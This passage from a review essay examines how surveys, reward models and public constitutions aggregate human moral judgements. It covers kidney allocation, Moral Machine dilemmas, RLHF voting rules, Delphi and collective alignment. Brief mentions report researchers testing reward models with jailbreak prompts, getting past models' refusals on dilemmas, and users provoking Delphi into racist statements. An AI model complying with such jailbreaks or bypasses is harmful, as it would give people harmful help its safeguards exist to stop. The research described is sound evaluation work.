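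Other comparisons provide less evidence about weighted sums. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree and a neural network on the pooled answers of 132 people. The tree predicted 77.6% of new answers and the network 76.6%, but the study reports no weighted sum for comparison. It describes human choices as sensitive to context, because people who usually favour the young may choose an older patient if the younger one drinks heavily and has had cancer. A weighted sum can also produce this reversal. The weights that Freedman and colleagues fitted rank a healthy 70-year-old who drinks little above a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer.

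*Morality is Contextual* (2025) reports a much larger gap, with 82% accuracy for an interpretable model and 40% to 54% for three standard ones. But those models sorted scenarios into moral contexts rather than predicting which option a person would choose.

### Using a neural network to find what is missing

A model with high average accuracy can also make large errors in particular dilemmas. On the Moral Machine data, Agrawal and colleagues' neural network was only slightly more accurate than their weighted sum. They used the network to find what the weighted sum had missed.

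The largest gaps between the weighted sum and people's answers are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 players killed four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of players killed the humans. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the largest gaps between the weighted sum and the neural network, which learns from similar dilemmas and is less affected by one strange result.

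The largest gaps arose when the car had to either swerve into an animal crossing legally or kill a human crossing illegally. In one such dilemma, 30% of players let the human die, but the weighted sum predicted 70%. Its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in value between the human and the animal. Most players seemed to follow a rule of saving humans over animals, even when the human was crossing illegally.

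The researchers added this rule as a feature, looked for the next gaps and repeated the process. Once they included combinations of up to three factors, the weighted sum matched the network's 76.8% accuracy, and people could still read its weights. But finding the right features took a very large data set, because the neural network did worse than the simple models when trained on few answers.

New experiments confirmed most of the patterns the researchers had found. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people, so the rule that humans come first seems to be weaker for criminals. Participants also tended to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less if an adult was with them. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted for this pattern were statistically significant.

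*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a neural network with 104,000 parameters, small enough for researchers to study its internal workings. It reached 77% accuracy on Moral Machine data, about the same as the improved weighted sum, although the two studies used different selections of the data.

*Centaur* (2024) presents a general model of human behaviour that can replace the specially trained neural network, so researchers don't need millions of answers. The paper uses it to study how fewer than 100 people chose between options that experts had rated, and finds that people sometimes chose the option with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had recommended it. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), Binz, Rmus and colleagues then had a language model revise the simple model automatically until it predicted people's choices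 about as well as the noise in their answers allows. The task had no moral content, so it is still unclear how well this works for dilemmas.

### When people would rather flip a coin

These models of kidney and car dilemmas were trained on surveys that required people to choose one of two options, so the models rest on the assumption that people want to choose.

 

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested that assumption by asking two groups the same 15 questions about who should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. The other group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

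On one question, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose between two patients picked the same one. Of the 62 people who could also choose a coin flip, 22 picked that patient, 5 picked the other and 35 chose the coin flip. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the forced answers would represent this as a firm preference, with a 90% chance of choosing the favoured patient, and a policy built on it would reject the other patient every time. McElfresh and colleagues found the same pattern with two patients who differed only by one drink a week. Nearly everyone who had to choose picked the lighter drinker, but most people preferred to flip a coin when they could.

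Researchers who allow coin flips still have to decide how to count them. Over all 15 questions, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient's share was 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if flips don't count at all. Both differ significantly from 83%. If the two groups held similar views, about 71% of the people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient when forced, so they leaned towards one patient but did not want to act on it.

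McElfresh and colleagues wrote down five possible reasons for indecision as mathematical models. Each is a random utility model in which the coin has a score as well as the two patients. In the simplest model, people flip a coin when the patients seem too similar:

score of A = u(A) − u(B), score of B = u(B) − u(A), score of the coin = λ

Here u is the person's weighted sum for a patient, and λ measures how readily she flips a coin. If A's sum is 0.5 higher than B's and λ is 1, she flips a coin 55% of the time, picks A 33% of the time and picks B 12%. If she has to choose, and draws again until she gets A or B, she picks A 73% of the time. From the forced answers alone, we couldn't tell that she usually wanted to flip a coin.

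In each of the other models, people flip a coin for a different reason: the patients are very different, neither seems deserving enough, both seem deserving, or neither is better in every respect. The researchers fitted each model to 20 answers per person and tested it on 20 more. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the similarity model fitted best for 29, and the model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving fitted best for 22. A standard model that doesn't account for indecision separately fitted best for only 5.

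A neural network was the best model for 30 people, more than any other model, but it was unreliable. For the median participant, it assigned a typical probability of 96% to the answers it had trained on but only 32% to new ones, slightly worse than guessing at random among three options. The differences between the simpler models were small, and 20 answers are too few to say with confidence why any one person flipped a coin.

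People may choose "flip a coin" for different reasons, and the reason matters for what a machine should do. If the patients seem equally deserving, either choice may be acceptable. If people think a lottery is the only fair method, the machine should hold one. If they don't want responsibility for the decision, they may want a doctor to make it. Paulo and co-authors raise a similar problem with offering "equal" treatment as a third option in surveys about self-driving cars, because people can understand equality in different ways.

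### Stated reasons and actual reasons

The interviews are evidence of how people explain their choices, which may differ from how they make them. Someone might choose a patient by instinct and then look for a respectable reason. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect considerations that participants did not mention. An interviewee who said that one child counts as much as two might still favour larger families across a hundred comparisons, but each interviewee made only three choices, too few to reveal such a pattern. Cousins and colleagues had hundreds of choices per person, but from different people, so they could not check those choices against the interviewees' explanations.

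Researchers could compare people's explanations with their choices by asking them for their rules, having them judge many cases designed to test those rules, and showing them where the two disagree. Random comparisons are inefficient for this, because people who apply a threshold and people who weigh a feature would answer most of them the same way.

Accurate predictions don't show that a model describes how people decide, either. Cousins and colleagues suggest that predicting choices may be enough for an online shop that recommends products. But decisions about who gets a kidney have no correct answer to check a model against, so they argue that people need to be able to examine how the model produces its decisions.

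The difference also affects who gets a kidney when a case falls outside the survey's range. The weighted sum that matched the threshold rule in 31 of 33 pairs was fitted to patients with at most two dependents. Suppose a patient with five dependents would gain one decade of life, and a patient with one dependent would gain three. The weighted sum gives them 5.5 and 3.9 points, so the first would get the kidney. The person it modeled would give them 2.5 and 4.5 points and choose the second.

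## Language models trained on human judgements

The kidney and car models score options by features that researchers chose in advance. A language model works with ordinary text, so people can judge its answers to any request without anyone first listing the features that matter. Companies that build chatbots collect many such judgements, mostly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a request with two answers and pick the better one. The developer pools these comparisons and uses them to fit a reward model, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the kidney studies. The reward model is a neural network that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original version.

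In an idealised form of that last step,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

where k sets how hard the training pushes. If one answer scores 0.5 more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 1.6 when k is 1 and by a factor of 12 when k is 5. Small differences between scores can therefore decide what users almost always see.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this process as a form of voting. When raters disagree because their values differ, the reward model has to reduce their disagreement to a single score. But nobody designed the vote, and the developer hires the raters. The reward model usually has no record of who gave which answer, so it contains no models of individual people that could vote on a new case.

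Developers don't openly choose a voting rule, and they can change the rule without meaning to. When raters disagree, many developers keep only the majority's choice before fitting the scores, because they regard the minority's answers as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step turns the procedure into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head comparisons they win.

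### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Without that step, the procedure ranks answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating another answer picked at random. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. The fitting program raises an answer's score if it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if it wins less often, until the predicted and actual averages match for every answer. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

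Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps pupils apply to college. High-income families make up 80% of its customers, and they would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose an answer that mentions the grant lowers usefulness by 1 point for each of these customers and raises it by 10 points for each of the others. On average, the answer adds 1.2 points per customer (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But it loses 80% of comparisons with answers that leave the grant out, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

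As with any Borda count, the result also depends on which other answers the raters see. In another made-up example, 60% of customers prefer essay tips to the grant answer. The raters also see a wordier copy of the grant answer, which everyone finds slightly worse than the original.

| Answer | Beats essay tips | Beats grant answer | Beats wordier copy | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
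| Essay tips | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Grant answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Wordier copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Including the copy gives the grant answer the highest score instead of the essay tips, because the grant answer always beats its copy. The fitted model predicts that 58% of customers will choose the grant answer over the tips, but only 40% do.

Near-copies are common because a language model tends to phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but someone still has to define "close". They also mention an old criticism that the Borda count favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

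### Overruling a unanimous preference

Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they apply the same weights to every answer and can't score each one independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that fitting such a model in the standard way can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must rank higher. Every standard voting rule meets this requirement.

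An invented example based on the first step of their proof shows how this happens. Raters compare three answers to a medical question. Sixty percent of them give an answer 1 point for each warning and 3 points for citing a source. The other 40% subtract 1 point for each warning and add 0.5 points for citing a source.

| Answer | Warnings | Source | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
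| A | 2 | yes | 5 | −1.5 |
| B | 1 | yes | 4 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

The majority prefers A to B and B to C, and the minority prefers the reverse. Every pair splits 60 to 40, so the best-fitting model puts the same score gap between A and B as between B and C. A has one more warning than B, while B has one more warning than C and also a source that C lacks. The gaps can be equal only if the source adds nothing, so the model gives 0.27 points per warning and zero for a source, although every rater values sources.

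Suppose one answer has one warning and no source, and another has a source and no warnings. Every rater prefers the second, but the reward model scores the first higher. Including comparisons between these two answers would not correct the mistake if they made up less than about 0.9% of the data. Averaging the raters' own weights would give 0.2 points per warning and 2 for a source, so the second answer would score higher, but this requires a separate model of each rater.

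Ge and colleagues also show that standard fitting can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences, and designed a rule that avoids both failures. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that produces fewer of these failures than the standard method on artificial and real data. Commercial reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, but Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the unanimity failure in more flexible models too. The theorems show that these failures are possible but don't establish how often they happen.

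### How far the result can fall short of average welfare

Even if the ranking respects unanimous preferences, it may serve people poorly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility actually achieved

Utility is how much a person values an answer, from 0 to 1. Each person chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably they pick the one they value more. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, they pick the one they value more 62% of the time.

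Suppose that 20% of customers value the grant answer at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the remaining 80% value the grant answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. If the first group picks the grant answer in 99.3% of comparisons and the second in 37.8%, it wins 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8%, or about half, overall. The other answers also win about half of their comparisons, even though their average utility is 0.08 and the grant answer's is 0.20. The majority's inconsistent choices help the grant answer here, since it would lose 80% of its comparisons if everyone always chose the answer they valued more.

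Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. If RLHF is free to pick any answer, its distortion is at most the square of this number, about 6.4.

The guarantee disappears when training has to keep the language model close to its starting version. Suppose that 97% of people value answer c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the other 3% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Raters then choose b over c 3.6% of the time and a over c 3.2% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the reward model scores b above a. This does no harm if the language model can give c, but if the starting version almost never gives c and training can't change it much, training pushes it towards b, which has an average utility of 0.03, instead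 of a, which has 0.19. In examples of this type, the loss can grow exponentially with β. These examples require raters to compare a very different mix of answers from the mix the language model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can get when the two mixes match.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback trains a model without using scores. The model's answers do at least as well as those of any rival model in direct comparisons. If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model mixes them. The method's distortion never exceeds the lower limit of about 2.5 in the example, even when training must keep the model close to its starting version. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules (2026)* traces the method to an older voting rule that chooses winners by lottery.

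Recording which rater made each judgement would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that two linked comparisons per rater can, under certain assumptions, show how preferences vary across a population. A single comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between two groups with strong opposing preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how pooling affects real reward models, using a public data set from the AI company Anthropic. Some raters had picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers, and others the less harmful. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness data for 4%, and one trained on both for 25%. The researchers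 also built a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they compared answers by the average of the range, the model preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts, worse than the ordinary model's 25%. Comparing answers by the low end of the range reduced this to 13%. In both cases, the new model was two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one at judging which answers were more helpful.

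### Delphi, a model trained on moral judgements

Most RLHF raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is only partly a moral question. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained specifically to predict moral judgements. A user types in a situation and gets back a short verdict such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) first described Delphi, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a journal article about it, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

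Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Jiang and colleagues built it by converting existing collections into questions and answers. Most of the judgements came from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers link their approach to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in people's judgements of many cases. Their method, unlike that of the kidney studies, did not involve modelling individuals or holding a vote.

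Delphi handles some changes of context well. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. In a test on 1,000 new examples from the Norm Bank, crowdworkers judged 92.8% of its answers correct. GPT-4 scored 79.5%, but it was given no examples of the task. Examples raised the older GPT-3's score from 60.2% to 82.8%. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of training on these raters' judgements than of which model understands morality better.

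*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, and points out that the data mix morality with other kinds of advice. For example, Delphi gives negative judgements of drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy and of drinking coffee if you are a Mormon.

Visitors to Delphi's website soon found worse problems. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful, and users easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements. The site added a disclaimer within days.

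Jiang and colleagues measured the bias using statements that paired 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6% of those about socioeconomic groups such as poor and homeless people. The overall figure fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so some of the errors may reflect how the world is rather than how people think it should be. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

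The researchers tried two remedies. First, they collected new judgements on about 78,000 queries from the website, including many about race and gender. Also training on these reduced the share of human-rights statements that Delphi rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they built a version that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and resolves contradictions between them. It did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions but 2% worse on ordinary ones. The second remedy resembles the proposal by Greene and colleagues that principles should constrain a vote. Rawls also later argued that principles and judgements should correct each other.

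### Who gets the kidney, according to language models

Delphi learned from judgements about everyday life, whereas Dickerson and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models agree with people about who should receive a kidney. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the preferences found in these nine may be out of date.

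The models mostly agreed with people when two patients differed only in age or drinking. They did not always agree about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them. The models differed more from people when considerations conflicted. People tended to put age before drinking habits, while many of the models did the opposite. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, regardless of that patient's drinking or history of cancer. On the contested comparisons from Boerstler and colleagues, most models often disagreed with the majority of people. They gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work, and less to waiting time.

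The models also rarely varied their answers. On 14 questions, an average of 17% of people disagreed with the majority. When the researchers asked the models the same questions 60 times, only 0.2% to 6% of a model's answers differed from its usual choice. Dickerson and colleagues object that this consistency hides reasonable disagreement. The objection is strong if a hospital uses the model to learn what people think, but weaker if the model is meant to carry out the result of a vote, because most voting rules would also give the same patient priority every time.

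Unlike the people in McElfresh and colleagues' study, the models seldom chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers worded the indecision option differently.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person.

| Model | Correct before, two options | Correct after, two options | Correct before, with coin flip | Correct after, with coin flip |
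|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

The best language model matched a decision tree after training on fewer than 4,000 examples, so it has no clear advantage for predicting choices between patients with three listed features. Its advantage would be in cases described in ordinary words, but the test didn't include any because it used the same format as the training.

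Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but mostly in different cases from the people they were meant to match. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. The researchers also showed a model some of one person's answers in the prompt, but it did not reproduce that person's preferences.

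### Trolley problems in a hundred languages

People all over the world use the same chatbots. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models on dilemmas based on the Moral Machine in more than 100 languages. Most did not match human preferences closely. The models matched them about as well in languages with little training data as in widely used ones.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* found in January 2026 that larger models come closer to human preferences. The distance shrinks according to a power law, meaning that each doubling in model size reduces it by about the same percentage. But a perfect match would also reproduce the Moral Machine players' bias against homeless people, so a closer match is not necessarily more ethical.

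*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) uses a different set of votes as the standard. It takes 27 scenarios from Absurd Trolley Problems, an online game that has collected over 100 million votes. The paper also asks models to justify their choices and checks whether the reasons fit the answers.

Forcing a model to choose can be as misleading as forcing a person to. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused at first to engage with Moral Machine dilemmas because of their safety training. A researcher who gets past the refusal learns which group the model would pick when pressed, but an ordinary user who asks the same question may only get a refusal.

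### Asking the public for principles

A developer can also poll people on written principles. In a method called Constitutional AI, a language model replaces many of the human comparisons by judging answers during training against a list of principles, the "constitution". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

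Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this in 2023 (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. On a website called Polis, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

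The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training could not meet, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Polis then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To choose statements, the researchers multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

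The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose one group contains 90% of participants and 98% of its members agree with a statement, while only 60% of the other group do. Overall support is 94%, but the product of the two groups' agreement rates is 0.59, so the statement fails. Unlike an average, the rule lets a small group block a statement. However, it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. With two groups, a small minority scattered across both has little influence.

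Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public constitution had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe the subject positively instead of refusing. The public's principles did no obvious harm to the model, but the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so the results do not show whether the model does what the public asked.

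*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises the process for offering no formal guarantees and proposes treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners. Such an election could select some principles that a minority favours. A rule that keeps only what both groups accept gives little guidance on the questions where they disagree, which are the questions dilemmas are useful for.

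OpenAI compared people's judgements about individual cases with the principles in its Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reported an exercise with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, which followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which opinions might differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political and sexual content and over criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

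OpenAI then looked for changes to the document that would reduce the disagreement. In one approach, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they reduced it. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final wording expressed what they meant. The exercise produced changes to a document, so it does not show whether a model trained on the new text behaves differently.

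OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. *Living constitutions* (2026), a successor to these experiments, proposes as a starting point for discussion that the public should help revise a constitution continually. Larger exercises will probably rely more on language models to process what people say. That carries risks because, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), summaries written by such models underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the models receive the contributions.

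### From dilemmas to open-ended requests

Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from the answers raters saw to new answers, from the chosen prompts to new ones, and from the raters to everyone who uses the system. A kidney program has to generalise much less, because each new case has the same features as the survey questions and the only decision is which patient to pick.

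Training on moral judgements helped Delphi with some other tasks. After further training on 100 examples of hate speech, Delphi detected it 4 to 6 percentage points better than the best model without Delphi's moral training. When the researchers used Delphi to choose among possible sentences for a story, people rated the resulting stories as more considerate than those produced by other methods. But both tasks involve judging short pieces of text, as Delphi had learned to do. Its high accuracy on familiar situations was a poor guide to how it would behave once members of the public could type in whatever they liked.

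The gap is wider for policies learned from trolley or kidney dilemmas. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. Nobody has listed the relevant features, and she may not have mentioned the most important one, such as what her father wants. The chatbot can ask a question, set out the considerations, suggest a compromise or decline to recommend anything. Weights for age and number of dependents don't help it choose among these responses. No study described here has trained a model only on life-and-death dilemmas and then measured how it handles requests like this, so there is little reason to assume the preferences carry over.

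Principles apply more widely, but a person or a model has to interpret them. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that its model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI acknowledges that this rule could mean many things, and that the ranking of answers depends on which model applies it. Even if the public votes for a rule, the model that interprets it also helps to determine what answers users get.

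## Whether votes on dilemmas should decide

Suppose a hospital had a polling system in which respondents never changed their answers, models predicted every answer correctly, and the method of combining answers treated minorities fairly. If the system showed that 70% of people would give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B, the hospital would still need a reason to follow the majority.

### From preferences to obligations

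Health economists face the same problem when they survey the public about which treatments a health service should pay for. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, give the example of a fitness-tracking app. Researchers can use a survey to predict which version of the app will sell best, then check the prediction against sales. But to conclude that a public insurer should buy the app with its members' money, they also need a moral premise, such as that the insurer should buy whatever most members want.

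That premise sometimes leads to terrible results. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) note in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that the Moral Machine never asked players whether a car should favour their own ethnic group. They expect many would have said yes, because in smaller studies with trolley dilemmas many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. A car should ignore such a preference, however strong. Large majorities have been wrong before, for example about the place of women in society.

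Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, accuses the Moral Machine's creators of wanting to find out what the public prefers and then take this as moral permission to program cars that sacrifice people outside the car to save those inside. That is unfair to Awad and colleagues, who wrote that public preferences need not be the "primary arbiter" of policy. The criticism applies better to Noothigattu and colleagues, whose car would act on the averaged votes, although only in emergencies that the law does not settle.

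Defenders of polling can argue from a better premise, that a vote is a fair way to settle a question when people disagree and the answer affects them all. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this idea to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". Programmers who build their own moral views into an AI impose them on everyone else.

Appealing to moral theory doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody has to choose the theory. Savulescu and colleagues point out that the main theories disagree even about the original trolley problem. Utilitarians would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Some philosophers who put duties first would not, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people the same chance of survival. The theories also rest partly on philosophers' intuitions about particular cases,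 which shift with the wording just as other people's do. It is hard to see why the intuitions of a few philosophers should count but not everyone else's.

The argument from fairness gives people who lose a vote a reason to accept the result even if they think it is wrong. It works best when both sides have a respectable case, as when people disagree about whether a long wait should count for more than extra years of life. It can't justify a rule that favours one ethnic group, because the people the rule would sacrifice have no reason to accept that the matter is open to a vote.

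### When a majority is likely to be right

A vote might also be evidence of what is right. Conitzer and colleagues relied on this idea when they suggested that a system built on many people's views could be morally better than any one of them. The best-known argument for it is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and that each of n people picks the right one with probability p, independently of the others. If n is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

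P = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. Adding voters makes a large difference:

| Each voter's chance of being right | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
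|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% | 47% | 42% | 26% | 2% |

As the last row shows, if people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large poll will almost certainly give the wrong answer. Past majorities that favoured slavery or the persecution of heretics were in this position, and polling more of the same people would only have made the error look more certain.

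Voters also have to make their mistakes independently. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time in four dilemmas out of five, but only 20% of the time in the fifth, where the picture on the screen triggers a common prejudice. On average they are still right 60% of the time. But when one person gets a dilemma wrong, the chance that the next person does too rises from 40% to 50%, because the mistake suggests that this is one of the misleading dilemmas. A large majority will be right about the four ordinary dilemmas and wrong about the fifth, so adding respondents cannot raise its accuracy above 80%.

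Savulescu and colleagues think that an intuition gains support when people in different cultures share it, as long as nobody has traced it to a bias. The jury theorem explains why this could be so, since people with different upbringings are less likely to make the same mistake. But Moral Machine players everywhere saw the same pictures and faced the same forced choices, and most of those who described themselves were young men. All the voters were also human, and humans benefit from a rule that saves humans before animals. Savulescu and colleagues mention that future generations may see the preference for saving humans as a prejudice.

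The theorem also assumes that the right answer is one of the options. If a car should ignore social status, a player who must choose between an executive and a homeless person can't vote for the right answer, so the theorem does not apply.

Baum raises a more basic difficulty. Saying that crowds get better results requires a standard for "better", and using the crowd's own opinion would make the argument circular. The standard has to come from some other moral view, which is what the appeal to fairness was supposed to avoid. Testing voters on cases where nearly all moral theories agree would give some evidence that we can trust them on harder ones, but people who are reliable about easy cases may do no better than chance on hard ones.

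### Choices made before anyone votes

Both defences of voting assume the public has a view that a survey can find. Baum argues that society has no single view of this kind, because the result depends on three choices the designers must make: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). A vote can't settle these choices, because someone has to make them before it can take place. Women in the United States, for instance, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

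A self-driving car illustrates the problem of standing. If it learns how fast to drive from its occupants, it leaves out the views of everyone else who has to live with the pollution. Baum cites a study in which an autonomous vehicle's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on its programming, which would be a large difference across all the world's cars. Surveys of adults also leave out the quarter of humanity that is under 15, although parents may speak for their children to some extent. Livestock have no one to speak for them, and robots that learned how to run a factory farm from humans alone might treat the animals even worse than farm workers do, because they would learn from the managers and lack the workers' empathy.

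In the dilemmas researchers have studied, the people most at risk often had no say. Anyone with an internet connection could judge which pedestrian a car should kill, including people who live far from any road where it might drive. Paid survey workers ranked kidney patients, and none of the models that voted on food donations in Pittsburgh represented the people who eat the food. Including the people at risk would help, but their answers might still understate what they could fairly claim. Rogowski and John give the example of poor people who have lived with neck pain or toothache for so long that they no longer expect treatment.

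How values are measured can matter just as much. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while a car that follows her answers about how people ought to drive will save energy, and either could be described as following her values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future benefits against present ones, in which annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit in 50 years counts about 22 times as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

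Some programs try to avoid these inconsistencies by estimating what people would think after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves a view. The philosopher David Benatar concluded by reasoning that having children is wrong, which would end humanity if everyone acted on it.

A designer who aggregates moral preferences has to decide how to handle values that people refuse to trade off against others. One person may hold that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. A program that measures how strongly they hold these views may assign infinite weight to both, even though they conflict. It can cap both weights, but then it misrepresents what both people believe.

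Baum concludes that polling can't relieve designers of moral choices, and that this weakens the case for it. But as Baum acknowledges, designers who program a moral theory face many of the same choices, such as whether animals and future generations count. Also, people who disagree about who should get a kidney may still agree on who should vote and how to count the votes. Designers who defend polling this way need to justify their choice of voters openly, which is hard to do if the voters were just whoever visited a website.

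Once a powerful system follows society's values, people also have a reason to change what it measures. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which describes later work by Baum, warns that they could try to change who makes up society through fertility policy or even genocide.

### Features that should not be on the ballot

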